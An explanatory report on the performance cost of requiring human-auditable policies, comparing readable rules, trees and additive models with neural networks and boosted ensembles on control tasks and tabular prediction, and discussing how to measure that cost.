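# The capability cost of requiring human-auditable policies

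## What counts as a human-auditable policy

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. Thermostats, bail-risk scores, game-playing programs and the software in self-driving cars all use policies. A policy is human-auditable if a person can read its complete decision rule and trace how it gets from any input to an action. Short programs, small decision trees, point scores and short lists of if-then rules can meet this standard. Large neural networks and ensembles that average hundreds of trees don't, because a person can inspect every number in them and still be unable to follow the decision rule. Researchers call such models opaque, or black boxes. Opaque models have the best scores on many tasks, so a regulator or an AI lab that required auditable policies might have to accept a loss in performance, which this report calls the capability cost.

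### One decision, written twice

CartPole, a standard test problem in machine learning, gives a small example. A hinge joins a pole to a cart, and a controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right many times a second. The controller receives four numbers: the cart's position *x*, its velocity *v*, the pole's angle *θ* from the vertical and the rate *ω* at which that angle changes. Each step with the pole up earns one point, and a run ends at 500 points.

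Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to write a controller for this task without training or testing it. One answer amounts to three lines:

```
score = 1.0*x + 1.7*v + 19*θ + 3.5*ω
if score > 0:  push right
otherwise:     push left
```

Suppose the cart is at rest half a metre right of centre, and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the left but is not rotating. The score is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, so the policy pushes the cart left.

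Kundu also trained an ordinary neural network on CartPole. On paper it looks almost as short:

```
h1 = f(W1*(x, v, θ, ω) + b1)     320 numbers
h2 = f(W2*h1 + b2)               4,160 numbers
(left, right) = W3*h2 + b3       130 numbers
push towards the larger of the two
```

Here *f* is a fixed function applied to each sum, and W and b stand for 4,610 trained numbers. Calculating one push by hand takes about 4,500 multiplications, from which the reader learns what the network does in one situation but very little about what it does in the next. Both controllers score the maximum of 500, so the readable rule performs as well as the network on this task.

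Opacity depends on the reader, and AI models can now extract some information from raw weights. Kundu gave Claude the weights of game-playing networks and asked which Atari game each had learned. Claude answered correctly in 14 of 20 attempts. It failed in all 14 attempts on CartPole networks to which Kundu had added dummy inputs and outputs, mostly because it guessed from their number. A person who relies on such a reading has to trust or check a second AI system, which is a weaker position than reading the rule directly.

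### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. The state is the situation the system is in, and the reward is a number it receives after each action. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with insulin control for type 1 diabetes. The state includes the patient's diet, exercise and weight, the action is a dose of insulin, and the reward is positive when blood sugar stays in the healthy range.

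Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give the usual formal version. The environment is a Markov decision process: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R*. A policy π maps states to actions. The return is the sum of rewards over time,

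G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return. Published scores usually leave the discount out, so a CartPole score is just the number of steps the pole stayed up.

The training algorithm for a neural policy starts from random weights, runs the policy, and records the results. It then adjusts the weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more probable, and repeats this for thousands or millions of steps. The standard method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected return from each state, and it limits how much each update gains from changing an action's probability. Performance can still drop during training. Kundu's CartPole network scored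 495 after 100,000 steps, 276 after a million and 500 after five million.

Many consequential decisions have only one step. For example, a court looks at a defendant's record and either releases or detains the defendant. A model whose risk prediction triggers that decision is a one-step policy, so most of the literature on readable prediction models is also relevant to policies.

### The auditable forms

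A sparse linear model multiplies a few inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. The three-line CartPole rule is one example. Doctors use scoring systems, which are sparse linear models with whole-number weights. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea that gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for at least 40, and −6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 are referred for testing. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she would be referred.

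A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve. The prediction is a constant plus f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and a reader can plot each curve separately. In a diabetes model, one plot shows how much each level of blood glucose adds to the risk. These models usually allow no interactions between inputs, or only interactions between pairs.

A decision tree checks one condition at a time, such as whether the pole is leaning right or already swinging back, until it reaches a leaf, which specifies the action. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of inputs at each node instead of a single input. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a framework for ordering jobs in a workshop, produces programs with tests of this kind. One test combines five measurements, including available operations with a weight of +1.20 and how much operation times vary with a weight of −1.84. If the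 total is above zero, the job with the most work remaining goes first.

A rule list is a column of if-then statements, and the first one that applies settles the matter. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida court data:

```
if male and aged 18-20:                    predict arrest within 2 years
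else if aged 21-23 with 2-3 prior offences: predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:         predict arrest
else:                                       predict no arrest
```

These forms overlap. Every rule list is a lopsided decision tree, and writing each path to a leaf as a rule turns a tree into a rule list.

A programmatic policy is ordinary source code with no learned network. It can do things that the simpler forms cannot, such as store information from earlier steps. A pole-balancing program in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) starts from a weighted sum like the one above. It also estimates where the pole will be a moment later, multiplies the weight on angular velocity by 1.8 if the pole is falling outward, and includes a term for the direction of the last push to keep the cart from switching back and forth.

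Two other forms keep the neural network and try to make it readable. In a weight-sparse network, training holds nearly all the weights at zero, so there are few connections to follow. Claude's CartPole rule is an extreme example of sparsity, although it was written without training. Claude put it into the same 4,610-number network that PPO had trained, and only six of the numbers are not zero. A concept-based network first turns raw input into quantities with human names, then decides from those alone. For the game Pong, it might extract the positions of the ball and paddle from the pixels and pass them to a rule that moves the paddle towards the ball. A person can read the second stage but usually not the first, so this form only partly meets the definition of auditable.

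### Reading the rule and explaining the model afterwards

The alternative to an auditable policy is to keep the opaque model and explain it after the fact. An analyst might fit a simple model to its outputs, or produce a heat map of the pixels that influenced an image classifier. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes this from transparency, which concerns how the model itself works. He argues that after-the-fact explanations can still be useful, since listeners learn something when people explain their own decisions without access to the workings of their brains.

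Rudin objects that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs, unless it makes the model redundant. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would itself be a readable model with the same behaviour, so there would be no reason to keep the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person relying on it does not know which ones.

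An explanation can also closely match a model's outputs while using different inputs, so a close match does not show how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so the fitted model could use race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations, but outsiders cannot check because the formula is secret.

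This argument shows that explanations can mislead but doesn't establish how often they do. An explanation that is right 99.9% of the time is probably good enough for low-stakes uses, but not for an auditor who wants to rule out a rare, serious failure, because that failure may well be in the remaining 0.1%.

Whether a policy counts as human-auditable depends on which model chooses the actions. Engineers often train a small decision tree to copy a neural network, a procedure called distillation. If they deploy the tree, an auditor can read the policy itself, but if they deploy the network, the tree is only an approximate explanation of the policy. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled a CartPole network that scored 500 into a tree that averaged 488, so the tree performed nearly as well as the network but was not the same policy.

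A plain-language explanation is still useful when the policy itself is readable. *Scheduling That Speaks* uses a language model to describe its programs, and suggests checking each description for faithfulness against the program, which must be readable for the check to work. The description may mention only concepts that occur in the program, and must give the correct sign for each weight.

### Tracing one decision and reading the whole policy

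Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that this can refer to either the work needed to trace one decision or the total size of the model. The two are about equal for a linear model but can differ greatly for a tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 yes-or-no questions, but any one case takes only ten. With 4,096 leaves, the tree contains 4,095 questions and a case takes twelve. A person refused a loan under such a tree could quickly check that refusal, though nobody could read the whole tree and say what it never does.

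Distillation commonly produces large trees of this kind. Ringer and Tokic allowed theirs up to 1,024 leaves, and the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task needed. Pruning cut it to six leaves with no loss of performance. They conclude that a policy must be compact enough to read and simulate, "not only explicit in form".

Lipton goes further and argues that linear models, rule systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree is harder to understand than a compact neural network. An auditable form therefore needs a cap on its leaves, rules, nonzero weights or lines of code. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees for the same reason, to keep them simulatable. It is less clear how high the cap should be. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, but also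 the observation that people distrust very simple explanations of complicated matters.

Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain Python with each operation spelled out, then measured proxies for Lipton's two meanings. They used the time to compute one action for tracing and the size in bytes for reading the whole policy. On simple control tasks, trees computed actions faster than neural networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure involves a human reader, and only user studies can show how well they track real understanding.

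A short policy can also be unreadable because its inputs mean nothing to the reader. One of the Breakout controllers in Kundu's study steers the paddle by comparing byte 99 of the game console's memory with byte 72. The rule is very small, but it is useless to an auditor who does not know that byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position and byte 72 holds the paddle's. Weights can mislead too. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

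Sequences of actions are harder to audit than one-step predictions because the reader must also work out how each action affects what happens later. In the three-line CartPole rule, the weight on *x* is positive, so when the pole is upright and the cart is at rest to the right of centre, the rule pushes the cart further right. This tips the pole to the left, and the cart then follows it back to the middle. The rule is completely legible, but a reader still needs some physics to see why a push that looks like a mistake works.

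### What an auditor hopes to gain

The most direct benefit of a human-auditable policy is that people can find rules that are wrong. Lipton describes a model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needs urgent care, these patients would have lost that treatment. Testing the model on the same hospital records would not reveal the problem, because the pattern holds there too, but a person who reads "asthma lowers risk" can see that something is wrong.

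An auditor can catch errors in programs the same way. *LangProp* (2024), which presents a method in which a language model writes and improves code, includes a first attempt at CartPole that averages 9.9 points out of 500. Random pushing gets 22.5 in Kundu's tests. According to a comment in the program, it takes no action when the pole is nearly upright, but the next line sets the action to 0, which pushes the cart left. CartPole has no option to do nothing. An auditor who read only the comments would have missed the error. The improved program, which also uses the pole's rate of turn and the cart's position, scores 500.

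Auditors also want to prove limits on behaviour. For the CartPole rule, one line is enough to prove that the push is always to the right when all four inputs are positive. For larger policies, a solver searches for counterexamples. Kohler and colleagues describe a query for LunarLander, a simulated landing craft, that checks whether the policy would thrust downwards in any state close to the ground. If the solver proves that no such state exists, that gives more assurance than testing could. Solvers can also handle small neural networks, but the time they need rises steeply with the network's size, so the advantage of a compact policy is one of degree. Such a proof covers only the action the policy chooses in each state. Proving what the craft does next also requires a model of the physics.

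The third hope is to establish who is responsible when a decision goes wrong. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms contain an error. Such errors have affected bail decisions. A defendant facing the Florida rule list could check their age and number of prior offences in a minute. A judge would see at once that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know. The company that sells the score suffers no consequences when the score is wrong about someone, so Rudin proposes legal duties for sellers of opaque models. Readable policies can also come with a record of how they were edited. Ringer and Tokic log every accepted cut to a tree with its measured effect on performance, so an investigator can trace a missing branch to the edit that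 removed it.

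## How the capability cost is defined and measured

Whether those benefits are worth having depends on how much performance people give up to get them. Raw scores are a poor guide. A loss of 12 points hardly matters in CartPole, where the maximum is 500, but it would be severe in Pong, which ends when one side reaches 21. The capability cost puts such losses on a common scale:

```
cost(k) = (R_ref − R_aud(k)) / (R_ref − R_rand)
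```

R_ref is the average return of a reference model, normally the best available opaque one. R_aud(k) is the return of the auditable policy under a size budget k, such as a maximum number of leaves, and R_rand is the return of a policy that acts at random. A capability cost of 0% means no loss, and 100% means the auditable policy does no better than chance. Ringer and Tokic distilled a CartPole network that scored 500 points into a tree that scored 488. Random pushing scores about 22.5, so the capability cost was (500 − 488)/(500 − 22.5), or 2.5%.

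The cost is negative whenever the auditable policy beats the reference. This can happen because training often fails to find the best possible reference model. A small policy may also overfit less, and so do better on cases that neither model saw in training. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared decision trees of at most 16 leaves with neural networks trained by PPO and with deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the return of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. On CartPole, their own tree method averaged 494, PPO 493 and DQN 306. The tree's cost is about −66% measured against DQN and roughly zero measured against PPO, where the one-point difference is well within the noise of three training runs.

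Costs above 100% are also possible. A tree with eight leaves can choose among at most eight different actions, so in a task that needs more than eight, even the best such tree could do worse than random play.

### The representation gap and the search gap

An auditable policy can fall short because its form is too small for the task, or because training failed to find the best policy of that form. Write R*(k) for the return of the best possible policy within the budget. The numerator then splits in two:

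```
R_ref − R_aud(k) = [R_ref − R*(k)] + [R*(k) − R_aud(k)]
                   representation gap    search gap
```

Suppose random play scores 0, the reference network scores 100, the best possible 8-leaf tree scores 92, and the 8-leaf tree that training produced scores 70. The cost is 30%, made up of a representation gap of 8 points (100 − 92) and a search gap of 22 points (92 − 70).

Further training cannot recover the 8 points. To get them back, the designers have to allow more leaves, supply better inputs, let each test combine several inputs, or switch to another form such as a short program. A better training method could recover the other 22 points, and the resulting tree would still have only eight leaves to read. Someone who saw only the 30% figure might conclude that requiring a readable policy greatly reduces performance, when most of the loss comes from a defect in the training.

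The term "representation gap" comes from work on training programs to imitate a neural network, called the teacher. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) explains that in this work the term means that the program cannot express the teacher's policy. The definition above is less strict because it compares returns, and a policy can match its teacher's return without behaving the same way everywhere.

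Measuring the two gaps separately requires R*(k), which is usually unknown. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, computed it for some small tasks. They wrote out every state and transition probability and turned the search for a tree into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables encode which test each node makes, which action each leaf takes, and how often the policy takes each action in each state. A solver searches for the tree with the highest return while lowering an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. When the best return found equals the bound, the solver has proved that no tree of that size does better.

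They compared these trees with trees from VIPER, a widely used method that trains a tree to imitate a teacher. The teacher here was an optimal policy of unrestricted size. All the trees had at most eight leaves. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is the optimal policy.

| Task | Best 8-leaf tree | Imitation-trained tree | Representation gap | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4×4 grid | 96 | 67 | 4 | 29 |
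| Frozen lake, 8×8 grid | 95 | 83 | 5 | 12 |
| Traffic lights | 100 | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| XOR | 100 | 34 | 0 | 66 |

In frozen lake, the player must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. In XOR, the right action depends on two inputs jointly, so training methods that pick one test at a time fail on it. The solver proved its tree optimal on seven of 13 tasks, where the representation gap was at most 5 points. On a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree that copied the optimal policy exactly needed 68 decision nodes, but a tree with seven earned the same return.

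The largest of these seven problems has only 533 states, however, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially with problem size. On the other six tasks, the solver reached a two-hour limit, so its results give only bounds on the two gaps. For a 12×12 frozen lake, the solver's best tree scored 68 and the imitation tree 19, so the search gap is at least 49 points and the representation gap at most 32.

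The 12×12 lake also shows why imitation does badly when the tree can have only a few leaves. The teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the map, so VIPER used some of the leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But the small tree could not follow the teacher that far, and it fell into holes on the left that those leaves could have helped it avoid. Longer training would not fix this, because imitation is the wrong objective for a policy too small to copy its teacher. Optimising the tree's own return avoids the problem.

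Nobody can compute R*(k) for an Atari game or a language model. A trained policy's performance is only a lower bound on what its form can achieve, so a published capability cost is an upper bound on the form's true capability cost relative to the reference used.

### Units of performance

Studies use several different units, and the same cost can look quite different in each.

For one-step policies, the usual measures are accuracy and AUC. Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is misleading when one outcome is rare. If 3% of borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 97% accurate. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If an opaque model has an AUC of 0.80 and a readable scorecard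 has 0.78, the scorecard loses 0.02 of the opaque model's 0.30 advantage over guessing, so the capability cost is 0.02/0.30, or about 7%.

Researchers usually report Atari results as human-normalised scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, give the standard definition, which rescales each game so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1:

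```
human-normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)
```

This formula does not include the best opaque model's score. If a readable program scores 1.0 and a neural network scores 10, the program plays at human level, but its capability cost is 90%.

Language models have their own unit of capability, loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower loss is better, and small differences have large consequences. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A readable model with a loss 0.05 higher on that sample would be more than two years behind at the older pace,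 and about four months behind at the newer one.

Loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A readable model that matched an opaque one on loss might still fall behind if it improved less during reinforcement learning.

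### Performance lost and compute multiplied

The capability cost can be stated as either the performance lost at a fixed amount of compute or the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the auditable form needs to match the opaque model's performance.

For language models, a scaling law connects the two. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fits loss as a function of training compute C:

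```
L(C) = a·C^b + c
```

Here b is negative, and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Now suppose that a readable and an opaque model both use compute C and reach losses L_aud and L_ref. The opaque design could have reached the worse loss with less compute, C/m. Putting both points into the curve and dividing gives the multiplier:

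```
m = ((L_aud − c) / (L_ref − c))^(1/|b|)
```

If c = 1.5, b = −0.05, the reference loss is 2.00 and the readable model's loss is 2.06, then the readable model's total loss is 3% higher, but its loss above the floor c is 12% higher. Since 1.12 to the power of 20 is about 9.6, the readable model needs almost ten times the compute. With b = −0.1 the multiplier would be only 3.1, so the result depends heavily on how well the curve fits.

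*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a real result in both units. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers replaced the activity at one point inside GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Compared with setting the activity to zero, the baseline used in earlier work, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance. In compute terms, the altered GPT-4 was as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, a tenfold multiplier. The first figure is high partly because setting the activity to zero makes the predictions so bad that almost any reconstruction scores well against it. The capability cost formula has the same weakness wherever random behaviour is extremely bad, as it is for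 text. The compute multiplier is therefore more informative for language models.

A multiplier only makes sense if the auditable policy can match the performance of the unrestricted one. The best possible 8-leaf tree in the earlier example scores 92, so no amount of extra compute would bring it to 100, and only the performance lost is meaningful. Weight-sparse language models improve with size, so a multiplier can be estimated for them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 100 to 1,000 for both training and running the model, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the extra compute as substantial.

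A multiplier also applies only at a particular scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Both figures are for a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, which is small by current standards. Because their models had learned from different data, Patel and Han could not compare them by loss, so they compared scores on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions.

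### Choices that bias a measurement

Comparing an auditable policy with an undertrained opaque model makes the capability cost look too small. On a traffic-light task in the 2024 experiments by Vos and Verwer, the better of two tree methods scored 28, DQN scored 30 and PPO scored −37. The measured cost would be small and positive against DQN alone, but large and negative against PPO alone. The sign reverses in the same way on the 12×12 frozen lake task. Pass marks can also hide a capability cost. Kohler and colleagues count the simulated robot task Hopper as solved at 2,000 points instead of the default 3,800, which they found too strict because their neural expert reached only 2,200.

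A reference can also be weak because it learned a different goal from the one in the test. In a car-racing simulator, earlier research found that neural drivers were faster than programs on the training track but crashed on new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly, so they retrained the networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easier training track, so the change did not make them reliable. Of those 13, 76% could also finish one new track and 69% another.

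The same researchers re-examined a comparison of programs and neural networks controlling Karel, a robot that moves around a grid. The programs received information only about neighbouring cells, through tests such as "front is clear", while one of the networks received the whole grid. After training on small mazes, the programs scored 1.00 on a 100×100 maze and that network scored 0. A simpler network that received the programs' local view and its own previous action also scored 1.00. However, a more complicated network with the local view had failed, so the difference in inputs did not fully explain the gap.

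Hand-built inputs can also leave part of the task out of the measurement. Kohler and colleagues used versions of Atari games that supply object positions instead of pixels. The measured cost therefore excludes the system, possibly an opaque one, that would have to find the objects in practice.

Reporting the best of many runs can make the cost look smaller than it is. Suppose that twenty policies all have a true return of 80, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the twenty will appear to score about 89. If the reference policy scores 90 and a random policy scores 0, the cost will look like 1% when it is really 11%. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem in the published results for CURL, a learning algorithm tested on Atari games. Those results used a maximum over evaluations and appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal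 and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

Choosing the best of several trees is legitimate because the user will deploy only one, but the reference should get the same number of attempts, and the chosen tree should then be evaluated in a new test. The size curves in Vos and Verwer's 2024 paper highlight the best of six runs, so they indicate what a tree of each size can achieve with some luck in training, not what a typical run achieves.

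A policy chosen for its score on certain episodes or patients will partly fit chance features of those cases, so testing it on the same cases tends to overstate its performance. Kohler and colleagues avoided this by running each selected policy again on 100 new episodes. Simple policies can have the same problem, particularly when someone has tried thousands of them or adjusted the rules by hand after each test.

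Measuring only the final policy's performance leaves out what an organisation spends on computation and labour to produce it. Kohler and colleagues trained roughly 40,000 small policies to obtain their comparisons. In their 2024 study, Vos and Verwer trained neural networks on 10 million steps of experience and their own tree method on about 15 million. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three small mechanisms that they interpreted by hand.

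**Averages can hide rare failures.** A policy that always scores 99 has the same average as one that scores 100 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest. Averages across tasks have similar problems. Agarwal and colleagues note that a few very high scores can dominate a mean, and that a median does not change even if nearly half the tasks score zero. They recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs and gives stable estimates from little data. It works well for comparing algorithms, but it discards the worst quarter of runs, which a safety auditor would want to see first. The performance profile, which they also suggest, suits an auditor better. It is a curve showing what share of runs exceeds each score.

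Whether neural or programmatic policies score higher can depend on whether the comparison uses average or best results. In a parking task, Rajabpour and colleagues tested policies on spaces tighter than those in training. The neural policies succeeded from 18% of starting positions on average, and the programmatic ones from 16%. But two of the 30 programmatic policies succeeded from all 100 starting positions, while none of the 15 neural policies did.

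### Measures of size

The capability cost also depends on which measure of size k uses. Tree size is usually measured by the number of leaves. The size of a rule list could be measured by the number of rules, but *BASIL* (2025), a method that evolves such lists, counts the conditions across all the rules. By this count, a list of three rules with six conditions each is twice as large as a list of nine rules with one condition each. This part of *BASIL*'s scoring has no fixed cap on size. It subtracts a penalty for each condition from the policy's average return, so a condition stays only if it raises that return by more than the penalty.

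*Scheduling That Speaks* limits a program's depth, meaning how many tests may be nested inside one another, to four. A depth limit does not restrict how many measurements each test combines, so two programs of equal depth can take very different amounts of effort to read.

For weight-sparse networks, researchers count nonzero weights in the whole network or only in the part that performs a given task. In one model that Gao and colleagues trained, the mechanism that closes a quotation with the right kind of mark uses nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an auditor who wants to know what else those components do has more than four times as many connections to check.

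Kohler and colleagues measure policies by size in bytes and time per decision. Both measures apply to any form of policy, but they can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. For example, a balanced tree with 128 leaves has 127 tests but uses only seven per decision, while a linear rule with 20 inputs uses all 20 weights every time. A limit of ten steps per decision would allow only the tree, and a limit of 50 lines of code would allow only the linear rule.

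## Sparse models, small trees and rule lists for predictions from tables

Readable models have done best on tables, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column records a fact about it, usually under a name that a reader understands. Many models that predict from tables are one-step policies. The opaque model usually used for comparison is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees, which consists of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs for building such ensembles.

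### Additive models match boosted trees but are large

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalised additive model and the most accurate readable model in most recent comparisons. Its training algorithm cycles through the columns, adjusts each column's curve a little at a time, and then adds terms for a few pairs of columns. The result is a set of lookup tables, so a reader can score a loan applicant by adding up one number for income, another for age and so on.

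Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven standard machine-learning models on twenty datasets. They tuned all the models extensively over 68,500 runs and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for predictions from tables.

A larger comparison from July 2026 supports this for EBMs. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested six methods on 24 real datasets about credit, marketing, health and prices, and on 16 synthetic ones. Each method was tuned only on inner splits of the training data. The results below are averages over the real datasets. The last column gives the capability cost, with LightGBM as the reference and an AUC of 0.5 as random guessing.

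| Model | AUC | Parts to inspect | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 | 0% |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 | 0.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 | 0.4% |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 | 2.2% |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 | 2.2% |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 134 | 2.8% |

The parts are leaves for the boosted trees, table cells for the EBM, and rules or weighted terms for the other three. By this count, the average EBM is bigger than the average XGBoost ensemble. The comparison is a little unfair to EBMs, because a single plot can show a hundred cells that form one curve but not a hundred leaves from different trees. Still, an EBM would exceed any size limit of a few dozen parts. The finding that additive models match boosted trees therefore helps an auditor who will accept a stack of plots, but it is of little use for estimating how much accuracy a ten-leaf tree would lose.

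### What compact rules and small trees give up

The bottom three rows of the table show much smaller models. RuleFit grows an ensemble of trees, turns their branches into if-then rules, and keeps a small weighted selection. IAIML, Krishnamoorthy's own method, builds a weighted sum of patterns that each combine at most two conditions. Its two versions differ in how they handle pairs of columns that matter only together.

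Across all 40 datasets, the two IAIML versions scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points (a point is 0.01) below the boosted trees and the EBM, while using 14 to 28 times fewer parts. The difference between IAIML-A and LightGBM was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but IAIML-A lost on 26 datasets and won on 13, so it probably performs slightly worse.

Even a model called "compact" can have 130 parts, far more than a person can keep in mind. RuleFit's rules typically join three or four conditions, so a model of this size can contain several hundred conditions. Unlike in a rule list, every matching rule adds to the score, so a reader has to check every rule.

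The synthetic datasets help to explain where compact models lose accuracy. To stay small, many methods first discard columns that predict little on their own. Suppose a disease occurs exactly when one of two medical tests is positive and the other is negative, and each result is a coin flip. Either test alone carries no information about the disease, but the two together determine it completely. Methods that screen columns one at a time would throw both away. IAIML instead computes

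```
interaction(i, j) = I(i and j; outcome) − I(i; outcome) − I(j; outcome)
```

where I measures, in bits, how much the columns reveal about the outcome. For the two tests this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, so IAIML keeps them. On datasets where pairs of individually weak columns interact strongly, IAIML beat every other method, boosted trees included. It did worse where three or more columns matter jointly, because its patterns cannot express such rules.

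Comparisons that include single small trees are rarer. In January 2026, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reported tests of interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It covered nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with four methods in both groups. The trees had a maximum depth of six, and so at most 64 leaves. The study compares the readable forms with one another, but it cannot give a capability cost because it included no opaque model for reference.

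EBMs scored highest at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. So on many of these datasets, a one-line formula predicted about as well as an EBM. Symbolic regression did relatively worse on datasets with many rows, which the researchers attribute to a selection rule that favoured very short formulas too strongly. Decision trees and plain linear models scored well below both methods.

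For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking almost disappeared. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the results for small trees, logistic regression and the other methods overlapped. This is probably because a tree with eight leaves can output only eight different numbers, while a yes-or-no decision only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Linear models ranked last on 44 datasets with numerical outcomes, but on 98 classification datasets the best linear entry finished slightly above tuned random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. Requiring readability therefore probably reduces accuracy less for decisions than for numerical predictions.

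*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also tested the methods on data that differed systematically from the training data. For numerical outcomes, the researchers held out a quarter of the range, such as all the highest values, as the test set. Decision trees fell in the rankings, while LASSO, a linear model whose training sets many weights to exactly zero, held up better. A small tree that does well on a random test split may therefore be a poor choice if the population is likely to change.

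### A stronger opaque reference

Tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees as the most accurate opaque models for tables. The foundation models are large neural networks trained on huge numbers of tables, most of them synthetic. Given a new table's labelled rows and an unlabelled case, the network predicts the case's label in one pass, without further training.

The main public comparison is *TabArena* (2025). Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, excluding duplicates, artificial problems and tables with fewer than 500 training rows, among others. Models receive Elo ratings, as in chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a model rated 400 points above another is expected to win on ten datasets for each one it loses.

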